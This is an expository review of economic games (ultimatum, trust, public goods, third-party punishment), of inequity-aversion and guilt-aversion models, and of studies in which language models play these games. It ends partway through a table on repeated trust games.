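# Promise-keeping and punishment of unfairness by language models in economic games

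## What are these games, and what do anger and guilt do in them?

Economic games are experiments with fixed rules and money at stake, in which each player's earnings depend partly on what the others do. Economists have run them on volunteers for decades to test the standard theory's assumption that people look after only their own earnings. But players often turn down money when their share is unfairly small, pay to punish cheats, and keep promises that nobody can enforce. Anger seems to motivate some of the punishment, and guilt some of the promise-keeping.

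In the last few years, researchers have had large language models play the same games. These models, which underlie chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. A language model keeps no winnings and does not obviously get angry. If it still rejects a bad offer, either the explanation for human rejections applies to it in some form or its behaviour has another source. To judge which, we need to know what a purely selfish player would do in each game and what people do instead.

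### The four games

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money, say $10, with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even one cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer only that. Few people play this way. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from experiments in several countries. Of these, 71 per cent gave the responder between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and fewer than 4 per cent gave less than a fifth. Proposers have reason to avoid low offers, because responders reject offers of around a fifth about half the time, according to *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003).

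Larger sums weaken this pattern but don't eliminate it. In one Indonesian experiment with about three months' income at stake, 57 per cent of offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes a study in villages in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the stakes rose, proposers offered smaller shares and responders rejected low offers less often. The paper also describes the usual way to separate a proposer's generosity from fear of rejection, which is to remove the responder's right to refuse. People typically give less in this version, called the dictator game.

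In the trust game, a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the receiver decides how much to hand back. If the sender passes $10, the receiver holds $30 and could return $15, which leaves both better off than if no money had moved. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who expects that keeps the money and neither player gains. Real players cooperate more than this, though not reliably. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) used a version that gave each player only two options. Without any communication, 56 per cent of first movers trusted their partner and 44 per cent of partners chose the trustworthy option.

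The public goods game creates the same temptation in a group. For example, four players might each hold 10 tokens and choose how many to put into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. Each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 of a token to that player, so a selfish player contributes none. If everyone does this, each player ends with 10 tokens, whereas each would end with 16 if everyone contributed everything. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 22 and the others with 12.

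How much people contribute depends heavily on the details of the game. Fehr and Schmidt describe conditions in which the vast majority contribute nothing, as the selfish theory predicts, and others in which groups come close to full cooperation. In the cooperative cases they cite, players could either talk beforehand or pay to punish each other afterwards. Neither option should matter to selfish players, because talking doesn't change the payoffs and punishing costs the punisher money.

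In the third-party punishment game, an observer watches one player treat another unfairly and may then spend some of his or her own money to reduce the unfair player's earnings, for instance $1 to take away $3. The observer has lost nothing and will get nothing back, so a selfish observer never pays. Many people do pay, which makes the game useful for distinguishing punishment from personal revenge.

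### Putting a number on unfairness

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to avoid them, a preference they called inequity aversion. For two players, the satisfaction of player *i* is

U = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own money and x_j is the other player's. The number α measures how much it bothers the player to have less than the other, and β how much it bothers the player to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α and stays below 1, since a player with β equal to 1 would burn a dollar just to shrink his own lead.

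If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, accepting leaves the responder with $2 and the proposer with $8. Accepting is therefore worth 2 − 6α to the responder, where α is the weight the responder puts on being behind. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects when α exceeds 1/3. For an offer of $3, accepting is worth 3 − 4α and the threshold rises to 3/4. A responder never rejects an equal split, whatever the value of α.

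The same numbers also give a price for punishment. Rejecting the $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so each dollar the responder gives up costs the proposer $4. In general, a player will give up a dollar if doing so reduces a richer player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α dollars. This threshold is $4 when α is 1/3 and $1.25 when α is 4. A player with an α of 4 is very keen to punish, and Fehr and Schmidt think some such people exist.

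The formula also applies to the observer in the third-party game, but a player compares himself with each of the others and does not care about inequality among them as such. Suppose that a divider has kept all of a $10 sum, the victim has nothing, and the observer holds $5 and can pay $1 to remove $3 from the divider. If the comparisons are averaged over the two other players, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, paying is worthwhile when α + β/2 exceeds 1. If the observer instead holds $12, more than the divider has, paying is never worthwhile, because it widens a gap that the observer already dislikes. An observer who punishes from that position has some motive other than disliking gaps between himself and others.

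A player who cares about fairness may still accept a low offer. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment in which several responders faced one proposer and a single acceptance closed the deal. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders had set their minimum acceptable offer at zero. One responder's refusal could not prevent the unequal outcome if another accepted, so even someone with a large α had no reason to refuse.

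### Anger and the rejected offer

The formula doesn't refer to feelings, so a large α could represent anger or a calm principle about how to divide money. *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1996) supports the anger interpretation. In its experiment, responders rejected offers most often when they could both judge how fair the offer was and hold the proposer responsible for it, and their anger explained the rejections better than their opinion that the offer was unfair.

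Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin (2009), in *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining*, point out two problems with that evidence. Pillutla and Murnighan inferred anger from open-ended answers, and they collected those answers before the responders decided, so the questions may have affected the decisions. Srivastava and colleagues instead kept the offer the same and varied what people thought had made them angry. Students first did a dull writing exercise. Some then read a warning that the exercise had left earlier participants angry for a few minutes. Finally, each student received an offer of either $1 or $5 out of $10.

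Without the warning, 16 of 20 students rejected the $1 offer, compared with 10 of 20 with it. A warning about sadness instead of anger had almost no effect (21 of 27 rejected the offer). All the groups rated the offer about equally unfair and reported about the same anger at it, but the students who could blame the exercise for their anger were less inclined to punish the proposer.

This is the best evidence here that anger causes rejections, because the experimenters manipulated anger instead of only measuring it. But the groups were small, and the difference is barely statistically significant. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar drop, from 14 of 15 to 16 of 27, but its warning also asked students not to let their feelings influence them, which makes the result harder to interpret. Anger also doesn't fully explain rejection, since in a preliminary study with 141 students,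 judgements of unfairness still predicted rejection after Srivastava and colleagues controlled for anger.

Sanfey and colleagues looked for the emotion by scanning the brains of 19 people as each played the responder in thirty $10 rounds. Ten rounds were with what participants believed were ten different people, ten were with a computer, and ten were control rounds with no partner. The experimenters had fixed all the offers in advance. Participants rejected about half of the $2 offers from people and about 60 per cent of the $1 offers, and they rejected the same offers significantly less often when a computer had made them. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the $2 is worth 2 − 6α in both cases, unless a computer's winnings don't count as anybody's. So rejections depended on who had made the offer as well as on the amounts.

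Unfair offers from people also raised activity in the anterior insula, a region that other studies link to anger and disgust, and participants with a stronger response there rejected more offers. But the same region responds to pain, hunger and thirst, and Srivastava and colleagues reasonably object that its activity can't show which emotion a person felt.

The impunity game is a harder test because rejecting an offer wipes out the responder's share but leaves the proposer's untouched. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* reports that 30 to 40 per cent of responders still rejected unfair offers in this game, against 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game, and that about as many rejected them in the impunity game when the proposer would never find out. Inequity aversion can't explain these rejections. Rejecting $2 leaves the responder with 0 and the proposer with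 8, which is worth −8α to the responder, less than the 2 − 6α from accepting for every α. Anger could explain them if people act on it without considering what rejecting will accomplish.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* concludes instead that people reject when an offer violates their code of behaviour and rejection has consequences, and that anger accompanies rejection without driving it. As in the other study, participants refused considerably less often when refusal couldn't reduce the proposer's share, but they reported more anger in that condition. Unfair offers also made them frown, but frowning did not predict who would reject. Anger probably pushes people towards refusing, then, but many angry people still consider whether refusing will affect the proposer.

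### Guilt and the kept promise

Charness and Dufwenberg built their trust game to test whether words alone could make people trustworthy. Player A chooses Out, which gives each player $5, or In, which lets player B decide. B then chooses Don't Roll, which gives B $14 and A nothing, or Roll, which gives B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12, decided by a die. Rolling gives A $10 on average and costs B $4. The die is there so that an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B chose Don't Roll or the roll was unlucky. If both players are selfish, B won't roll, so A expects this and chooses Out. Each then gets $5, although In and Roll would have given each of them an average of $10.

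In some sessions B could first send A a written note on any subject except B's identity. One note in Charness and Dufwenberg's transcripts begins "Choose in, I will roll dice" and goes on to explain the odds. Without notes, 44 per cent of Bs chose Roll and 56 per cent of As chose In. With them, the shares were 67 and 74 per cent. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and bind no one, so they should not change what selfish players do. Across these sessions and others in which staying out paid $7 each, 79 per cent of the Bs who had promised to roll did so, against 33 per cent of those who had sent some other message or none. Notes from A to B had no such effect (39 per cent of the Bs who received them rolled).

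Their explanation is guilt aversion. A guilt-averse player loses satisfaction from giving others less than the player believes they expected. Write τ for B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. Rolling is worth $10 on average to A, so B believes that A expects 10τ, and choosing Don't Roll lets A down by that amount. With γ for B's sensitivity to guilt, B compares

- Don't Roll, worth 14 − 10γτ
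- Roll, worth 10

and rolls when 14 − 10γτ is below 10, that is, when γτ exceeds 0.4. If B is sure that A is counting on the roll (τ = 1), a γ just above 0.4 is enough, meaning that a dollar of disappointment inflicted on A weighs on B like 40 cents of B's own money. If B thinks that A gives it even odds (τ = 0.5), γ has to be twice as large. A promise works, on this account, by raising τ. Once B has said "I will roll", B supposes that A believes it, and breaking the promise becomes more expensive.

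Inequity aversion can give B a reason to roll, but it can't explain why a promise would matter, because the note doesn't change any payoffs.

Charness and Dufwenberg asked the participants about their expectations and paid them for accurate guesses. In every treatment, the Bs who rolled gave higher guesses of how much the As expected of them than the Bs who didn't roll. That fits guilt aversion, but it would also fit a less interesting explanation that Charness and Dufwenberg discuss, in which people who have already decided to roll assume that others expected them to.

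The difference in expectations also seems too small to explain the difference in behaviour. Bs who had made a promise put τ at 63 per cent on average, and the other Bs at 55 per cent. By the formula, that difference lowers the γ needed to roll from about 0.73 to about 0.63. This would raise the share who roll from 33 to 79 per cent only if nearly half of all Bs had a γ in that narrow range. Averages of rough guesses can mislead, and the Bs who chose to promise may have been more trustworthy to begin with, but promises seem to do more than shift expectations.

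People may also dislike breaking their word, whether or not anyone is relying on it. Charness and Dufwenberg considered a fixed cost of lying and argued against it. With B's guess held constant, Bs who could send notes were no more likely to roll than Bs who could only receive them. They also pointed to settings such as poker, where people deceive each other without guilt because no one expects the truth. Later work gives the idea more support. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, used an experiment that separated the promise from the expectation, and concluded that people prefer to keep promises for their own sake. Ismayilov used the Charness and Dufwenberg game but withheld some of the notes from A, who therefore could not rely on any promise in them. Among Bs whose note went undelivered, 39 per cent of those who had promised were trustworthy, against 11 per cent of those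 who hadn't.

There is less support for another suspicion, that people kept their word because the experimenter was watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the original experiment under a double-blind procedure meant to rule out this pressure, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original's.

A player may keep a promise out of guilt over disappointing a partner or out of a dislike of going back on their word. Only the guilt should grow with what the partner expects, so an experimenter can help distinguish the two motives in a language model by changing the partner's expectations in the prompt and seeing whether the model's choice changes.

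### Why a costly emotion can pay

Anger leads a person to give up $2 to hurt a stranger, and guilt leads a person to give up $4 to avoid hurting one. Two economists, Jack Hirshleifer in 1987 and Robert Frank in 1988, argued that such dispositions can be worth having because they make threats and promises believable. By the formulas above, a proposer who knows that the responder is selfish offers next to nothing, but a mostly selfish proposer who knows that the responder's α is 0.75 has to offer $3 out of $10. The angry responder earns more without rejecting anything. Likewise, an A who can tell that B would feel guilty chooses In, and B gets $10 instead of the $5 that a B known to be selfish would get. This works only if others can see the disposition and the person would still act on it when doing so no longer benefits them. Someone who would recalculate at the last moment can't make a believable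 threat. That may be why people still refuse unfair offers in private, when they have nothing to gain by refusing.

### Putting a language model in a player's seat

A language model plays by writing an answer to a prompt, a text in which the researcher sets out the rules, the model's role and the sums involved, and asks for a decision. Polachek and colleagues, for instance, gave ten models the wording that the villagers in India had heard, with short additions at the beginning and end, and told them to reply with only a number.

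The payoffs are only words in the prompt. No model receives the rupees, and adding a 200,000-rupee condition cost the researchers nothing. The wording can still affect offers. In half of the conditions, the prompt mentioned that the player already had 493 rupees, and nine of the ten models tended to offer a smaller share in those conditions, whereas prior earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers. Whether the partner is a person or a machine is also only a phrase in the prompt, though Sanfey's participants cared about the difference.

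Researchers put the same question to one model many times instead of testing many subjects. The answers vary because the model sometimes picks a less likely next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it does. Polachek and colleagues asked each model 150 times in each of 20 conditions. The 150 answers are draws from a single system, not responses from 150 people, and their spread depends on the temperature as well as on anything like differences of character. If a model rejects an offer in 40 per cent of its runs, that needn't resemble a population in which 40 per cent of people have an α above some threshold.

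Researchers also summarise a model's repeated answers in different ways, which affects comparisons between their percentages. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected five answers per situation and took the most common one as the model's decision, so three matching answers out of five count the same as five. The study's rates are therefore shares of situations, and they don't show how much the model's answers varied within each situation.

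That study shows another common shortcut. The prompt describes a game with announcements, for example a public goods game in which each player may contribute between 0 and 5 tokens, and lists what the other players have said they will do. These other players don't exist, and the researchers assign the model its own announcement so that every model faces identical temptations. If the model then picks an action other than the announced one, they record a lie. This is a clean way to measure whether a model keeps to an announcement, but the Santa Barbara students wrote their own promises, and a model might treat an assigned announcement more lightly than one it had composed.

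Many studies also give the model a character, or persona. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told their models to be greedy, fair or selfless, and the models almost always picked strategies to match. When a model with a fair persona proposes an even split, this shows that it can follow a description, but tells us little about what it would do without one. The study also departed from the standard rules by allowing up to five rounds, with both players getting nothing only if they had not agreed by the end, so rejecting a first offer was closer to haggling than to punishment.

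A prompt that tells a model to "maximize your payout" in effect sets α, β and γ to zero. Accepting $1 out of $10 is then the correct answer, so the result shows how well the model follows instructions. Asking for human-like behaviour can have the opposite effect. When Polachek and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to respond as a human would, seven of the ten raised their ultimatum offers, most of which were already more generous than the villagers'. A model trained on decades of writing about the ultimatum game can copy what people are supposed to do in it, so copying is an obvious alternative to anger as an explanation for its choices.

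Even a neutral prompt involves choices. Some models answer at once, while reasoning models first write out a long chain of thought, which a request for only a number may or may not suppress. The wording that Polachek and colleagues borrowed was also slanted, because the original researchers had phrased it to draw out low offers so that responders would have more of them to reject.

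## Do language models reject unfair offers?

In an early experiment, described in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) used five of OpenAI's GPT models to simulate other people's decisions in the ultimatum game. They gave each model a short record of a game that stopped just before the responder's decision. In one example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. They measured how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject" for every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10 and for 10,000 pairs of names.

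Only the most capable of the five models reproduced the human pattern. Its responders nearly always accepted half or more of the money and rarely accepted $0 or $1. The other four models' responses barely changed with the size of the offer. Two predicted acceptance almost every time, one predicted rejection almost every time, and in the fourth about 60 per cent of responders accepted an offer of nothing. If the researchers had tested only low offers, the model that rejected almost every offer would have seemed to be punishing unfairness.

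The players' names also affected the acceptance rate. In the most capable model, men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, whereas women accepted $2 from a man about 20 per cent of the time. Human studies of gender in this game have conflicting results. A pair of names that made acceptance more likely at $2 also made it more likely at $3, and the correlations among offers from $1 to $4 were above 0.9. The experiment tested only whether the model predicts that someone like Ms. Huang will refuse an offer, not whether the model would refuse one itself.

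### Asking the models for their own limit

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, questioned six models directly, without the invented characters, as both proposers and responders. Anyone can download five of them: a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, two sizes of Meta's Llama and a small model from Mistral. The sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The sum at stake was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and its opponent was a human or another AI. Each combination had at least 50 fresh runs, and every answer had to include a number and a short rationale.

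The prompt explained the game and asked each responding model for the lowest share it would accept, without showing it an offer. The study therefore gives cut-offs instead of rejection rates for particular offers. A cut-off of 25 per cent of $10 implies that the model would reject $2 and accept $3. The table shows each model's average offer and average cut-off across all conditions.

| Model | Share offered as proposer | Lowest share accepted as responder |
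|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |

Four of the six models would, on average, accept less than a fifth of the money, an offer that people reject about half the time. Every model also offered more, on average, than the minimum it would accept.

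These averages hide a lot of variation, but most of it is predictable. Araujo and Uhlig found that the sum and the identities of the two players explained 84 per cent of the variation in the larger Llama's cut-offs and 94 per cent in the smaller one's. The exception was Mistral, where they explained only 2 per cent because its answers scattered widely whatever the prompt. As the sum rose, most models moved closer to the selfish benchmark, although GPT-5 mini was already there. The opponent's identity had large and inconsistent effects. Four models offered more to a human than to an AI, while Gemma offered humans about 24 percentage points less. The larger Llama offered nearly the whole sum when it played for itself against another AI, but told a human proposer to offer about a fifth.

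Araujo and Uhlig call the offers above one half an "altruistic mode", and inequity aversion doesn't explain them. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula nobody rejects an equal split, so a proposer who offers more gives up money and ends up with less than the other player. The models' rationales describe rejection as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and give the other player $9. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this comes from training models to be helpful assistants, which is plausible, but they didn't compare any model with a version without that training. They also warn that a rationale may not describe how the model arrived at its number.

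Their remaining result is that the models earn less than they could. To estimate how much less, they assumed that a human responder rejects anything below 25 per cent and that an AI responder uses the model's own average cut-off. The larger Llama, playing for itself, lost about 96 per cent of its potential earnings because it gave the money away. GPT-5 mini lost only about 8 per cent against another AI but about 60 per cent against humans, because it made offers that it would have accepted itself but that were below the assumed human cut-off.

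A model's offers don't necessarily show that it expects unfair ones to be rejected. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, only as proposers. Five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse, and the other five offered less.

### The weight on unfairness that the cut-offs imply

A cut-off can be turned into a value of α, the weight that a responder puts on being behind in the inequity-aversion formula. Write s for the responder's share of the sum, so that the proposer keeps 1 − s. For each dollar at stake, accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s) and rejecting is worth 0. A responder is indifferent at the cut-off, so

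α = s / (1 − 2s)

This expression doesn't depend on the sum at stake. Multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand scales the money and the dislike of the gap equally, so a responder with a fixed α should name the same minimum share at $10 and at $10,000.

DeepSeek-R1, playing for itself against a human proposer, did not. These are the cut-offs on the regression line that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to its answers, with the α each implies.

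| Sum at stake | Lowest share accepted | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 27.3% | 0.60 |
| $100 | 22.6% | 0.41 |
| $1,000 | 17.9% | 0.28 |
| $10,000 | 13.1% | 0.18 |

At $10 the model would refuse $2.50, like a person who minds inequality a good deal. At $10,000 it would still refuse $1,300, but the implied weight on inequality is less than a third as large, so no single α fits both answers. People depart from the formula in the same direction. The Indian villagers in the study that Polachek and colleagues followed also rejected low offers less often as the stakes rose. The departure is therefore stronger evidence against the formula than against a similarity between the model and people.

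Other models do have a roughly constant weight α. GPT-5 mini's is about 0.002 at every sum, which is indistinguishable from pure selfishness. When Gemma plays for itself against another AI, its cut-off falls only from 19 to 16 per cent over the whole range, so α falls from 0.31 to 0.24. Mistral's average cut-off stays between 46 and 48 per cent, which implies an α of about 7, well above the 4 that Fehr and Schmidt allowed for the people most eager to punish. Mistral's figure is only rough, though, because small changes in a cut-off near one half change α a lot.

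When the larger Llama played for itself against another AI, it demanded a larger share as the stakes rose. Its fitted cut-off for accepting an offer went from about 2 per cent of $10 to about half of $10,000, so it would accept 25 cents out of $10 but refuse $4,000 out of $10,000. Neither payoff maximisation nor the usual human pattern would produce this.

### A selfish or fair-minded character, and one low offer

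People differ in how readily they reject unfair offers, partly because of personality. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, tested whether models would show the same pattern if the prompt gave them a personality. They used the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. Their prompts described five levels, from a character who puts fairness and cooperation above personal gain to one who pursues his own interests ruthlessly. Seventeen downloadable models played the responder 1,000 times at each level and each of two temperatures. The offer was always €8 out of €40, which a responder should reject if α is above 1/3.

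Overall the models accepted this offer 80 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the benchmark of 2,087 human responders studied by the psychologists Hilbig and Thielmann. The averages match by coincidence, since individual models behaved very differently. Five models accepted the offer in every run at every level, while a version of Llama 2 with its refusal training removed accepted it in about 20 per cent of runs. Differences between models accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in responses, while the assigned personality directly accounted for only 4 per cent.

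Acceptance rose from 69 per cent at the fairest level to 92 per cent in the middle, then fell to 75 per cent at the most selfish. The human rate changed far more, by about 76 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels of the trait, but Ferraz and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction. They write in their introduction that selfish people accept unfair offers more readily, yet they report in their statistical results that the odds of acceptance fall by 60 per cent with each standard deviation of the trait. Their claim that the models reverse the human pattern holds only if the statistical results are right. Their claim that personality affects the models much less than humans as responders does not depend on the direction.

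As proposers, the same models followed their characters closely, and the share of fair offers fell from 91 per cent for the fairest characters to 17 per cent for the most selfish. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that a responder has less room for interpretation than a proposer, because €8 is more than nothing. This can't be the whole explanation, since the human responders faced the same choice and their personalities made a large difference to their decisions.

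The models' explanations did change with the personality. The share that mentioned fairness fell from 89 to 9 per cent across the levels. Ferraz and colleagues found the same shift in wording among responders, but their decisions hardly changed with it. A model's mention of unfairness is therefore weak evidence of why it accepted or rejected an offer.

In a follow-up with five models, the researchers tied the personality descriptions to the game. The fairest character was now described as feeling compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost, and the description of the most selfish one stated that €8 is better than €0. Acceptance rates then rose with selfishness, but every model's rates moved further from those of humans. These prompts almost gave the models the answer. In small tests of two of OpenAI's commercial models, GPT-4.1 gave erratic answers, and GPT-5.1, the newest responder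 in any of these studies, accepted the €8 at every level of selfishness.

Prompts can also ask models to reason about the other player's mind, which psychologists call theory of mind. Yadav and colleagues had six models describe their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both before deciding. They scored the results against shares they judged typical of people, such as half for a fair responder and at least 60 per cent for a greedy one. Reasoning about both players brought the accepted splits closer to these norms than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. But the advantages of particular reasoning methods mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for repeated games with the same model not being independent.

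The greedy characters were also not very greedy. When two of them played each other, they reached agreement in about 94 per cent of games. Greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, so their partners usually settled for well under half. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models cooperative, but did not test this explanation on models without such training.

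### Accepting anything, holding to a cut-off, and rejecting by degree

A responder could accept any positive amount, as a selfish player would. GPT-5 mini does this most clearly. Its average cut-off is equivalent to about 2 cents out of $10 and does not change as the sum grows. The larger Llama comes close when it advises a person, asking for about 7 per cent of $10 and next to nothing of $10,000. GPT-5.1 and the five models that always accepted €8 may belong here too, but Ferraz and colleagues made only one offer, and a model with any cut-off up to 20 per cent would have given the same answers.

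When the smaller Llama advises a human responder, its cut-off is instead half the sum at every stake and against either kind of opponent. The model is probably applying a rule that fair means equal, without weighing the cost of enforcing it. A dislike of inequality would have to be implausibly strong to explain this cut-off. A responder who demands exactly half must refuse $4.99 out of $10, and giving up $4.99 to take $5.01 from the proposer requires an α of about 250. Mistral's average cut-off is also close to half, but its individual answers vary by about 17 percentage points around it, so it doesn't apply the rule consistently.

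Groups of people reject very low offers more often than moderately low ones, and so did Aher and colleagues' most capable model. Theirs is also the only study here that tested its models on every offer, so only it could directly show a curve of rejection rates. But a smooth curve doesn't necessarily mean that any one responder becomes gradually more inclined to reject as offers fall. A group of people with different fixed cut-offs would also produce one, as would Mistral if its scattered cut-offs were applied to a range of offers. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would have to give one model the same full set of offers many times, with a neutral prompt and no invented character.

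Some models don't fit any of these patterns. The larger Llama's standard for accepting an offer rises with the stakes when it plays against another AI, and three of the older models Aher and colleagues tested gave nearly the same answer to every offer. If a model would also reject $10 out of $10, its rejection of a low offer is not a response to unfairness.

### What a refusal means when the money is text

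People give up money when they reject an offer, which makes their rejections informative. A model gives up no money, so the meaning of its rejection depends on the prompt. In Aher and colleagues' study, a rejection is the model's guess about how a stranger would respond. When Araujo and Uhlig's models advise a person, a rejection is a recommendation. In Ferraz and colleagues' study, the model is mostly playing an assigned character when it rejects an offer.

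A rejection may not be hostile. In the haggling games of Yadav and colleagues, selfless responders were acting in character when they rejected an offer for being too favourable to themselves.

Araujo and Uhlig's models came closest to making a choice of their own when they played for themselves, but the minimum share they would accept still depended on whose money the prompt described. Against an AI proposer with $10 to divide, the smaller Llama would accept about 23 per cent for itself but told a person to hold out for half. Gemma set a higher minimum for itself, about 19 per cent, than for the person, about 11 per cent. If something like resentment at low offers explained these minimums, one would expect the models at least to agree on whether it is stronger when the offer is made to them.

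The form of the question also matters. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested four models on a set of games that included the ultimatum game. Replacing an open-ended answer with a list of options significantly changed the models' output in about half of the games. Araujo and Uhlig asked for a number, while Ferraz and colleagues asked for a choice between accepting and rejecting, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues also reviewed twelve published experiments on models and found that only some mentioned payment in the prompt, and that the payment was always hypothetical. Now and then a model objects to the premise. In one reply they cite, a model explained that, as an AI, it could not "accept tokens as payment".

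When a language model plays for someone and rejects an offer, that person loses the money. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various moves would be if a person made them, or if a language model made them on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the shared norm instead of a private opinion. They judged it more appropriate for a person to reject an offer from a language model than the same offer from a human, but they judged a rejection by a language model no less appropriate than a rejection by a human.

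Sanfey's participants, by contrast, rejected a computer's low offers less often than a person's. The most likely reason for the difference is that Sanfey's computer was not bargaining for anyone, whereas a model that bargains for its owner passes the gains on to someone. In other experiments that Niszczota and Antoniou cite, people demanded more when a language model made the offer. So people would apparently tolerate a model that turned down a bad deal for them. Judging by its cut-offs, GPT-5 mini would take almost any deal, and Ferraz and colleagues warn that anyone bargaining against such a model could exploit it.

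## Do language models repay trust when nothing has been promised?

Anger at unfairness would show in the ultimatum game, when a player rejects an offer. Guilt or gratitude would show in the trust game, but only in how much the receiver returns. The amount the sender passes on measures trust, because the sender is risking money on a stranger's goodwill. The amount the receiver returns measures trustworthiness, and in a single round with no promise beforehand, returning anything requires a motive other than profit.

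Many experiments test language models only as the sender. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), for example, gives a model a persona and the sender's role, and scripts every receiver. Such a study can show that a model trusts others as people do, but not whether it would repay trust.

### How much of the sender's money is trust

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background. They gave these personas to OpenAI models and to the downloadable Llama 2 and Vicuna families. Each persona could send up to $10, and most sent something. Most personas played by GPT-4 sent more than the $5.97 that human senders averaged in a comparable experiment.

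A sender may also pass on money out of kindness, without expecting any back. To separate the two motives, the researchers also ran a dictator game, in which the transfer still triples but the receiver can't return anything. The difference between the two games shows how much of the transfer depends on expecting a return. People sent $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, so about 40 per cent of their transfer depended on it. GPT-4 sent $6.9 and $6.3, a difference of about 9 per cent, so it gave away most of its money even when no return was possible. Xie, Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. The effect is in the same direction, but it is a quarter of the size and only just statistically significant, and smaller models such as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 didn't show it.

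Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested how a model's expectations of people affect how much money it sends them. They trained copies of the downloadable model Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about why people use AI chatbots. One set of documents described users who mostly wanted to help others, and a matching set described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. The copies trained on the documents about exploitative users expected less money back and sent less to unfamiliar people.

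The researchers then showed each copy a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had returned very little. The copies trained on the exploitative account sent that player $0.08 on average. When a random device with the same record decided the return, they sent $7.19. A sender who cared only about its own payoff would send nothing in either case, because the record shows such low returns. The $0.08 is close to that selfish choice, but the $7.19 needs another explanation. It can't be kindness to the other player, who receives whatever isn't returned in both cases.

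The copies seem to react more to a person's decision to keep the money than to losing it. Similarly, Sanfey's participants accepted low offers from a computer that they refused from people. In a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the copies trained on the exploitative account also sent more to the device than to the person, but the gap was smaller ($3.5 against $1.5).

A model can also fail to act on its own forecast. After a record of ten generous exchanges with an AI-assistant user, copies trained on the helpful account and copies trained on the exploitative account both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10, so a profit-seeker would send everything. The first group sent about $8.6 and the second sent $3.7.

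### Ten rounds with the same receiver

In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025), a model played the sender for ten rounds, receiving $10 in each, against a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled money. The prompt included the number of rounds remaining, the average amount the receiver had returned, and an objective, such as being helpful or maximising profit. The table shows the model's final earnings as a share of the most it could have earned had it known the receiver's behaviour in advance.

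| Model | Maximising profit, half returned | Maximising profit, all returned | Being helpful, half returned | Being helpful, all returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 75% | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 70% | 85% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 67% | 33% | 89% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 67% | 40% | 98% | 96% |

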